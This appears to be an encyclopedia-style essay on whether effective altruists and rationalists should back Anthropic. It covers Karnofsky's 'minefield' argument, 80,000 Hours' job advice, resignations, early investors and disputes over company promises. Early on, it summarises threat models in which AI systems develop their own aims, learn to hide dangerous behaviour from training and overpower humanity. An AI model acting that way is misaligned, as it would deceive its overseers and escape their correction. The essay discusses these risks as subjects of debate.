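# The debate among effective altruists and rationalists over supporting Anthropic

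## Karnofsky's case for careful companies in the AI race

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. They focused mainly on global poverty at first, and have since put much money and talent into reducing the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The rationalists are an overlapping community around the web forum LessWrong, where much of the early argument about that risk took place. Both groups supplied early staff and investors to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

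All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's management for The Information. They disagreed with OpenAI's direction on safety, according to the investors' site inter.capital. They started Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Anthropic is now a frontier company, one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

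Many effective altruists and rationalists think advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about whether a company run by people who share that fear makes extinction less likely. Supporters argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. Critics say that another strong competitor makes everybody go faster. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of effective altruism's main grant-making foundations, set out the supporters' reasoning in December 2022, two years before he joined Anthropic.

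### Racing through a minefield

Karnofsky's essay "Racing through a minefield" discusses what he calls the deployment problem, which is how a developer should act when it may be close to building extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. The essay assumes three claims he argued for in earlier posts. The first is that AI systems could, some time this century, automate everything people do to advance science and technology. The second is that such systems might develop aims of their own and defeat humanity unless developers make a particular effort to prevent it. The third is that developers may be unable to tell whether that effort has worked, because training that punishes dangerous behaviour can also teach a system to hide it until nobody can stop the system.

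A company that hurries may cause a disaster itself, but if it holds back, a less careful company may cause one instead. Even a company with a powerful and safe system has to worry about what others are building. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield, where every racer wants to be in front and a single mine could endanger them all.

Karnofsky then sorts actors (companies, government projects and so on) into cautious ones, who take the danger very seriously, and incautious ones. He hopes that at any given moment the cautious actors together can contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. This may well require powerful AI, for instance to find and patch security holes or to watch for dangerous projects. If cautious actors refrain from AI development entirely, the incautious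 ones will probably end up with the stronger systems. So cautious actors have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves.

This was close to the common view at the time. In *Against SURA*, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for the race to continue.

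Karnofsky recommends more than staying near the front. The six kinds of action he lists include alignment research, which tries to make systems behave as their designers intend. He warns that making a system safe enough to sell could take far less work than making it robustly safe. Threat assessment means measuring how dangerous systems are and demonstrating it to others, if necessary by deliberately training a model to show a dangerous pattern. Selective information sharing means spreading safety techniques widely while protecting a model's weights (the trained numbers that more or less are the model) from thieves. Global monitoring would begin with agreed tests and voluntary commitments, and grow into regulation and treaties under which governments could stop dangerous projects. Defensive deployment means releasing AI only when it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but then releasing it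 urgently to help protect the world from less careful developers.

The remaining item is avoiding races, which is hard to reconcile with reading the essay as a licence to compete. Karnofsky imagines two companies that would each love to go slowly but worry that the other will not. He suggests they might strike a deal, which could be anything from sharing safety information to merging. He adds that markets do not naturally produce such deals and that the companies would have to design them around antitrust law.

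In a footnote, Karnofsky writes that a developer should, in theory, deploy a system if holding it back would be riskier. In practice, he adds, the evidence is hard to assess, and a developer can easily drift towards thinking "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it."

The essay's argument is about cautious actors in general. It justifies supporting Anthropic only if Anthropic is cautious, will stay cautious under commercial pressure, and does not speed up the race so much that the harm outweighs the benefit of its caution. Most of the later dispute is about these three conditions.

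### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has directed more than $4 billion in grants. He led the foundation for seven years and sat on OpenAI's board for four of them. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025), who reported it in Fortune the next month.

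In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview Rob Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Karnofsky described his job as advising Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Wiblin disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. Much of Karnofsky's work was on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on the safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable. He later defended the policy's 2026 revision.

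Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, and asked whether that much money might distort a person's judgement. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said that he had never cared much about money, that he did not expect anyone to believe this, and that people should weigh his arguments rather than trust him. He also gave the marriage as a reason for taking the job, reasoning that a nonprofit's value lies largely in its neutrality and that nobody would have thought him neutral wherever he worked.

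The stake has presumably grown. Fortune gave Anthropic's value as $60 billion when Karnofsky joined, and inter.capital put it at $965 billion by June 2026. In October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a public sale of shares. The conflict of interest also applies to the minefield essay, despite its early date, because Karnofsky was already married to a co-founder when he wrote it. His interest is a reason to give little weight to the parts of his argument that rest on his personal impressions, though not a reason to think the argument false. A good deal of the argument depends on one of those impressions, his reading of what rival companies want.

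### Three ways to lower the risk

In the interview, Karnofsky described three ways to reduce AI risk that he said are open only to a company competitive at the frontier.

Karnofsky argued that a company can develop protective measures and make them cheap enough that its rivals will adopt them. His example was Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against "jailbreaks", which are tricks users employ to get a model to give help it should refuse. He said that it took a good amount of effort to make the filters work at all, and more to make them cheap and practical. He had seen the same approach succeed when Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly because the change cost them little, though the campaigners had to accept that conditions for the hens would be better but still not good.

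Another argument is the race to the top, Anthropic's name for the idea that a responsible company at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their own standards. In Karnofsky's version, this happens through hiring. If talented people prefer to work for the more responsible company, its rivals have to compete on responsibility, and may come up with measures that Anthropic never thought of. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei adds that the forces involved are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, which ties the safety case to commercial success.

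Finally, a company with powerful and popular models can see how people use them and how the models misbehave in tests. It can publish what it finds regardless of what its competitors do.

As an example of what careful companies have achieved, Karnofsky pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which has spread through the whole industry. He conceded that some people regard it as a commercial improvement with little bearing on catastrophe. A concession from a critic is more useful evidence. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

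Wiblin raised the possibility that several companies adopt good practices and the most reckless one builds the strongest model anyway. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic's measures would do little if only Anthropic used them. If most of the leading companies adopt them, he expects those companies to win because they would have most of the resources, just as police mostly prevail over criminals who follow no rules. He does not regard that as certain, and he conceded that it would not hold if the reckless company were also in the lead.

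### Reluctant racers and willing ones

A common objection to this argument is that the race itself is the problem, because it is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. On this view, every AI company would like to slow down but none dares to go first, and a company that races because the others are racing contributes to the problem. Companies A and B in the minefield essay are in this position.

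By 2025 Karnofsky thought the picture was badly wrong about AI. He told 80,000 Hours that too many developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. If everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected only "a slight slowing down" and, on balance, a worse outcome. He would still like progress to be slower, and would probably favour a pause if others thought as he does.

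Some people defend staying out of the AI race by arguing that one should choose as if for everyone who reasons the same way, so that one company's restraint counts as restraint by many. Karnofsky answered that this works only where decisions are correlated, and that his own decision is almost no evidence of what others in the race will do.

Wiblin replied that the picture may have been more accurate earlier. In 2019 there were two main companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, and in 2021 Anthropic became the third. All three had leaders who worried about the technology. Karnofsky accepted that a withdrawal would have slowed AI development more then, but he thought the effect would still have been moderate. He also thought the time gained would have been worth less, because few people knew how to use it. This defence is weaker than the one he gives for 2025, and it covers the years when Anthropic's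 founders made their choice.

Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would have "egg on my face" if it turned out that everyone secretly wanted to slow down, and that he would be astonished to learn that Elon Musk did. His view of the rivals was tested, in a way, in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*).

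In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, the LessWrong writer rahulxyz (2026) points out that the companies went on to release stronger models within weeks, and that their chief executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023 without slowing down afterwards. But those releases do not settle the matter in Karnofsky's favour, because reluctant racers in a prisoner's dilemma also keep racing until they have an agreement they can rely on. The companies' behaviour can distinguish the two accounts only when somebody offers them a binding deal and they either take it or find reasons to refuse.

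There is also some reason to suspect that Anthropic's staff judge their rivals too harshly. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at the company before resigning, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that distrust of competitors is a large part of how Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier. Staff would find their own acceleration harder to defend if they came to see OpenAI more charitably.

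### Where the balance would tip

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides need to believe. The figures here are an illustration and not an estimate. Let R be the risk of an AI catastrophe in a world without Anthropic. Suppose that Anthropic's safety gains, including those it passes on to others, cut the risk by a share b, and that the extra speed it brings to the race raises the risk by a share a. If the two effects multiply, the risk with Anthropic is

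R × (1 + a) × (1 − b).

This is smaller than R only if (1 + a)(1 − b) is less than 1, which means a is less than b/(1 − b).

If b is 10%, the limit for a is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If R were 20%, the safety gains alone would bring it down to 18%. If acceleration then raised that figure by 5%, the risk would be 18.9%, still an improvement. If acceleration raised it by 15%, the risk would be 20.7%, and the world would have been safer without the company. For small values of a and b, the rule is roughly that the harm from acceleration must be smaller than the benefit from safety work.

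Nobody has measured either number, and informed people's judgements about them conflict. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in effect argues for a substantial b, saying that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Karnofsky's account of willing racers is an argument for a small a. Zarkesh thinks a is large, because Anthropic has pushed the frontier itself, helped Chinese developers who learn from its models' outputs, and driven OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI.

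The two halves of Karnofsky's case are also in tension. For *a* to be small, rivals must be largely indifferent to what Anthropic does, but for *b* to be large, they must copy its safeguards and compete with it on responsibility. He reconciles the two by arguing that a company with no fear of AI may still adopt a measure that costs almost nothing and pleases its recruits. That seems right for jailbreak filters but is much less clear for a safeguard that would delay a company by months. Karnofsky himself warned in the minefield essay that the most helpful actions might go well beyond what commercial incentives would produce.

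### Everyone's idea of the careful company

A reader commenting on another post in the same series as the minefield essay raised the most lasting objection, which is that every AI company will believe it can be the careful one, giving each a further reason to keep making its models more powerful. The reader added that even a careful company will find it hard to know when it should pause. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He answered that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to decide sensibly, but that in practice much work remained to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards.

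In 2023 Karnofsky helped produce such standards by working with the evaluation group METR and others on the idea behind responsible scaling policies, in which companies specify in advance what protections they will have in place once their models can do certain dangerous things. But in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that anyone who took these policies for ironclad commitments would be disappointed, and that companies were unwise to make such commitments. He suggested either judging a company by its overall record of decisions, compared with those of its competitors, or trusting no AI company at all.

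This is a reasonable reply to the first half of the objection, since outsiders can compare what companies have done, whatever each believes about itself. It helps less with the pressure on the people inside. Zarkesh, who credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and real sacrifices, describes how insiders who believe their company is the one most likely to do good come to see keeping it ahead as altruistic, and find compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

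Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, Karnofsky said that no level of capability would by itself determine when to stop. He would stop and turn to safety research if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether an AI was able to take over or wanted to, he would ask whether announcing a pause would bring regulation and restraint elsewhere or only ridicule. But in a 2022 essay, he assumed that the evidence would probably be ambiguous. Under his rule, the decision would then depend on a political forecast by people with a stake in the answer.

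### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a different criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). He says he has no confident answer to whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility takes on an even greater one, to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make racing necessary. He argues that, by that standard, Anthropic does not act sensibly even given its own leaders' view of the world.

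One of his examples is a television interview in September 2026. Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to the question of whether Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic. (Coxon disowned Amodei's account of this almost at once.)

The objection has force because Karnofsky's premises do not answer it. If rivals will race regardless, only something that binds all of them can make the situation safe. Karnofsky says much the same when he writes that he sees no route to a really low level of risk without government policy. A company that races for this reason should care more about getting such rules passed than about staying ahead.

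Anthropic's defenders can cite what the company has already done. Amodei lists steps that he says cost it commercially in an October reply to a critic, which was written before Soares's post and which Mowshowitz reprints. They include strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, at a time when regulation was unpopular. His September essay asked the whole industry to slow down, and his November essay proposes principles for legislation. Zarkesh adds that the company has taken in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps Amodei lists were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The list is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic behaves like any other company. But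 Soares asks for everything in the company's power, and a company can take many costly steps and still fall well short of that.

Karnofsky replies differently in his interview, arguing that plain speaking achieves little. He said he constantly tells people that he finds the situation terrifying, and it "doesn't seem to have much effect". He expects political will to come from new evidence about the dangers, or from an incident that people can understand. Plain speaking may achieve little for an adviser on a podcast, but when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of rival companies endorsed it within days. This suggests that the same words have more effect when they come from someone who runs a frontier company, and that Soares is right to care how Amodei answers the question.

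## Whether to take a job at Anthropic

Many effective altruists and rationalists have had to decide whether to work at Anthropic. Their answer can differ from their view on whether the company should exist. A person who thinks Anthropic makes the world more dangerous might still do useful safety work there, while an admirer might do harm by making its models stronger.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours first published its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in June 2023. In May 2024 its staff decided to revise the guide because the events of the previous year had made them more worried about frontier companies. The current online version keeps most of the text they finished that August. The overall recommendation has always been "it's complicated", but the detailed advice has become much more cautious.

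### Which jobs help and which harm

In the first version of its advice, 80,000 Hours guessed that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful", but thought that many jobs that involve this, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. It argued that no sharp line separates capabilities work from safety work, and that a fairly cautious company that moves fast may keep less cautious ones out of the field. Slowing down now might also lead to a more sudden jump later, it said, because the world's computing power would keep growing in the meantime. The charity had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to such jobs, and it published the 11 answers it received. It declined to choose between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When a reader asked for a more opinionated guide, the writer reported having no confident view to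 offer.

In its revised guide, 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI. Researchers do this directly, while salespeople, recruiters and fundraisers do it indirectly by making the company more successful. A more successful company can attract more investment and build faster, which leaves everyone less time to make the technology safe.

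The charity favours technical safety research, some research and advocacy on governance, designing company policies such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, and information security. People in these jobs can often work with stronger models and more computing power than they would outside, and they can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. The charity tells readers to avoid work on making models more powerful, and jobs in business, product, marketing, communications, sales and operations. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good.

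That exception is broad. Anyone who accepts Karnofsky's argument for careful companies, and thinks Anthropic is one, could use the exception to justify taking a sales job there. For most vacancies, then, the advice depends on a disputed judgement about the company, which safety researchers can partly avoid making.

The charity now gives more help with that judgement than it did in 2023. It criticises OpenAI at length, noting that senior safety staff left in 2024, reportedly after the company failed to give them the computing power it had promised. It also cites AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety and gave Anthropic the highest mark. But it warns that all the companies face the same commercial pressure, which will make them behave more alike. It tells applicants to look for actions that require a company to give something up, and to be wary of what employees say, since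 people choose to work at companies they believe in.

Much of this evidence is more than two years old, as is the charity's impression that training ever larger models does the most to bring powerful AI closer and that later stages of training matter less. Companies have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and usually comes after the initial training. An engineer can therefore no longer assume that working on the later stages does less to bring powerful AI closer.

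### The job board

Job seekers can miss the guide's warnings, because the charity also runs a job board where they can click from a listing to the employer's own page without seeing the guide. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic complained that the board didn't warn applicants about how OpenAI and Anthropic had behaved, and that some of the listed jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work.

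Raemon (2024), in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, accepted that the charity should publish a nuanced guide, but disagreed with its contents. Raemon argued that doing good inside such a company takes unusual skill and knowledge of its internal politics, and that a job board sends people there who have neither. Raemon was less sure about Anthropic than about OpenAI, and guessed that Anthropic's listings should stay up with a disclaimer. One commenter counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

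The charity's staff replied that a listing does not endorse the employer. They restricted the OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and then revised the board's wording, a revision Raemon called an improvement. In 2025 they said their policy was to post no capabilities jobs at frontier companies. That policy addresses much of the complaint about which jobs the board lists, but not about how it presents them. That summer a visitor found that three of the first five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the guide was much harder to find. The visitor suggested sending people to these jobs through the guide. This would take the charity little effort and would be consistent with its advice to think carefully before applying.

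### The case for always refusing

Some people who work on AI risk tell engineers to turn down any job at a frontier company, including a safety job. They argue that these companies put far more effort into making models powerful than into making them safe, so one more safety researcher changes little. The researcher's results may also help the rest of the business. Training on human feedback, for instance, made chatbots much easier to sell. If the researcher discovers something important about safety, a confidentiality agreement may keep it inside the company.

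They also doubt that a newcomer can change a company from within. The newcomer would have to reach a senior position without absorbing their colleagues' outlook, then push against the company's financial interests long enough to make a difference. Staying on as a potential whistleblower is no easier, because junior staff see the least and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, which they may waste by speaking too early or too late.

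The argument that one more researcher changes little applies to nonprofits too, so the choice depends on where that person would achieve more, and Anthropic can offer better access to the models. Secrecy is a real but partial drawback, since Anthropic publishes a good deal of its safety research and even critics value some of it. The warning about incentives is harder to answer. 80,000 Hours itself reports that people it consulted advised against these jobs because colleagues can change a person's mind without giving a good argument.

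Safety researchers also have more places to work than they once did, including government institutes and nonprofits that test models. In September 2026 Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google, both for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

### If somebody else would do the job

Many people who consider these jobs reason that the company will fill the post whatever they decide. To see how much this matters, let w be the effect of a candidate's work in the post, let n be the effect that the next candidate's work would have, and let f be the chance that the company would fill the post with that next person. Taking the job then changes the total by

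w − f × n.

Suppose the next candidate would have 90% as much effect in the job. If the company is certain to hire that person, the first candidate adds only 10% of the job's effect. If there is a 50% chance that the job would otherwise stay unfilled, the first candidate adds 55%. The same calculation applies whether the work does good or harm, so nobody can use replacement to excuse a capabilities job and then claim full credit for a safety job.

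80,000 Hours finds the argument that someone else would do the job anyway weak for capabilities jobs. A company makes an offer because it expects that candidate to do the work better than the next one, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit would mean more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work, even if others would do it.

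The guide also quotes an anonymous adviser who takes the other side. The adviser argues that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the field, while the skills and contacts that person gains could be worth far more to safety later. The charity does not reject this reasoning outright, but it is wary because people can use it to justify unethical acts. The fraction is also misleading, because only a small share of those authors work on the most capable models, and one more able researcher on a frontier company's training team adds proportionally much more to that work.

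Another version of the argument is that if somebody must do capabilities work, it should be somebody who cares about safety. A commenter made this argument to Raemon, who answered that the departures from OpenAI suggested that caring about safety had not achieved much there. The charity thinks the hope of influencing a company's culture should not be a big reason to join.

Replacement works differently in safety jobs because suitable people are scarcer. Conor Barnes, who manages the charity's job board, has observed that applicants with excellent credentials often do not quite fit, because many of these roles require a lot of background knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. The right person adds nearly the whole value of the job if the next candidate would do much worse. But the formula leaves out the valuable safety work that person would probably have done elsewhere. For a strong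 safety researcher, the main drawback of joining Anthropic may be giving up another safety job.

### A safety researcher who joined

Joe Carlsmith said this was a large part of his own uncertainty. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how dangerous AI might be. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025, ten months after Karnofsky. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character and the written specification of how Claude should behave.

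Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He writes that there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause, or do much to bring about, humanity's extinction or complete loss of power, and that anybody who works there should face up to this. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may build it anyway.

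He went because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without the company, but concedes that one should also consider what its staff would be doing instead. He does not think his choice depends on this estimate. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular person's work can push in a better direction. He believes some safety researchers are right to work at companies he thinks are more harmful than Anthropic.

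Carlsmith also answers people who think safety advocates should focus on halting AI development. He supports a coordinated halt, but points out that most versions are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He has less to say to those who worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He agrees that this is a real problem and accepts that he is adding to it.

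A more specific doubt about Carlsmith's new job is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their specification, and better wording would not help with those. He gives this some weight, but replies that an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly conceived, and that the specification also affects other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

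Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to have his shares lose their value. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he would take shares at all. Someone whose judgement of Claude might show that further training was unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had acknowledged the risk of distorted incentives, but refusing the shares would have been a much better safeguard than living modestly.

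Another reader thought the post amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith should campaign for a treaty instead. The post is more consistent than that, because Carlsmith's grim premises are mostly about the industry and do not settle whether one philosopher does more good inside it. The post is weaker on what happens if things go badly. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

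### Two who resigned

Jacob Coxon, who agreed with much of this, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

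The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the blogger paddo.

Coxon and Carlsmith could both have made the right choice. Pretraining is near the top of the list of work that 80,000 Hours warns against, while Carlsmith took the sort of job it recommends. Coxon's question also points to a limit of the replacement argument, which depends on the assumption that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. A researcher who leaves publicly can affect what others do, even if leaving quietly would change almost nothing. But few resignations attract much attention, so a researcher thinking of leaving cannot count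 on having that effect.

Shaya Zarkesh's departure is harder to reconcile with the charity's advice, because his doubts were about the company as a whole. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and resigned about three months before publishing his letter to former colleagues in late 2026. He left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. By his account, the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to believe that pushing towards AI that improves itself was desirable. If he is right, the company's strategy can change substantially after a person takes a job there.

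Zarkesh blames this on the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead of less trustworthy rivals, and he thinks the same belief has made cooperation harder between companies and with China. Any agreement to slow down will involve ambiguous cases in which each company has to trust the others' good faith. It will also have flaws, and he worries that people at Anthropic may be unable to tell a sound objection from one motivated by competition. He cites OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, with no assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but he grants that OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits its own position.

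Testimony like this is good evidence of how people at Anthropic reason. Coxon and Zarkesh worked there, gave up well-paid jobs, and independently describe the same belief about rivals. Neither can show that AI would have advanced more slowly without the company, because working there doesn't reveal what would have happened if it hadn't existed. People who leave may also judge a former employer harshly to justify leaving, and people who stay have reasons to think well of it. Carlsmith wrote his post before his first day, so it is evidence of why a careful person might join, but not of what he found there.

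Zarkesh writes that he did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. These people may have influenced him, as his old colleagues did. But 80,000 Hours advises people who take one of these jobs to keep friends outside the company and to be financially ready to quit. His experience suggests that they should do both before they have any doubts.

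## Whether Anthropic has earned its funding and praise

Carlsmith and Zarkesh went to work for Anthropic. Other effective altruists and rationalists gave it money or recommended it, mostly because of what they believed about its leaders' intentions. Five years on, those beliefs can be compared with Anthropic's record.

### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a good deal of AI safety work, led the $124 million funding round that Anthropic (2021) announced in May. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who set up Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, also invested. The company did not say how much each investor put in.

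Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, in 2022, and named Sam Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors. Tallinn invested again, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. According to Mathews and Goldman, FTX contributed $500 million, or about 71% of the total from both rounds. The investment gave FTX little control because its shares carried no votes. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold at least $884 million worth of the shares to repay customers.

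Anthropic has now raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first two rounds come to about half a percent of that, but their importance depends on whether the company could have started without them.

Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic on LessWrong, where he describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had refused. He gives more when he is richer, and he expects his donations to matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. He accepts that investing is harder to defend if one asks what everyone in his position should do, but he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

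Wei Dai, another prominent figure on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or hold a stake that might bias him in its favour.

The claim that someone else would have stepped in is stronger for investments than for the jobs that 80,000 Hours considered, because a venture capitalist's dollar buys as much computing power as Tallinn's. But safety researchers would not have taken a venture capitalist's investment as a sign that someone they trusted had looked at the company and approved, and Tallinn concedes that investors like him may have helped with early recruiting. He also concedes that he cannot easily sell such shares, so his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon.

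Moskovitz and Tuna have reportedly given away their Anthropic stake, so they no longer have a financial interest in the share price, though whoever received the shares may now have one.

### What the leaders said about the frontier

Moskovitz's recollection also bears on a long-running dispute about Anthropic's candour. He came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known among rationalists, talked to Amodei at length in October 2022. Gwern remembers a more specific policy, under which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first. A critic who collected the evidence in 2025 reported that Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

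In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier. Later releases have done so routinely.

Nobody has produced a written promise. Gwern wrote from memory, after Moskovitz's belief had become public, and Singh's account is second-hand. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said more vaguely that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is close to the practice Gwern describes, but Anthropic did not promise to continue it.

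Some Anthropic employees gave much the same answer when a LessWrong writer raised the matter at a social gathering. They said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the de facto priority at the time. The writer later suggested that Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what they heard, or that Amodei might have spoken carelessly, changed his mind, kept things vague to reassure an important backer, or lied. The writer thought even carelessness would be serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

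The evidence best fits a change of mind. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei said that the race to the top works far better from the frontier. He called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly", which is not how people usually describe their original plan. Zarkesh's account of a strategy that shifted in stages also supports this reading. If so, Anthropic may have broken no promise, but it still owed an explanation to the backers and recruits who had relied on the earlier plan.

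One AI safety researcher thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but also thinks its leaders were either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. These views are compatible, because a person could approve of the strategy and still give less weight to Amodei's future assurances.

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic made one commitment that outsiders can check. It said it would act as though AI might prove extremely hard to make safe until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, and that it would "sound the alarm" if the worst turned out to be true. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would have no way to control the technology. Critics find this hard to reconcile with the commitment, and note that the head of one of Anthropic's own alignment teams had said in December 2024 that new research counted against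 the scenarios in which AI is easy to make safe. In September 2026 Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, which is much closer to what the statement described, though it came three and a half years later.

In September 2025, another critic looked at the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and other future co-founders published the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The critic argues that this work drew competitors into the field and helped bring a product like ChatGPT forward by years. The essay is openly one-sided, and its estimate of the time is a guess.

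### Coming first and being safe enough

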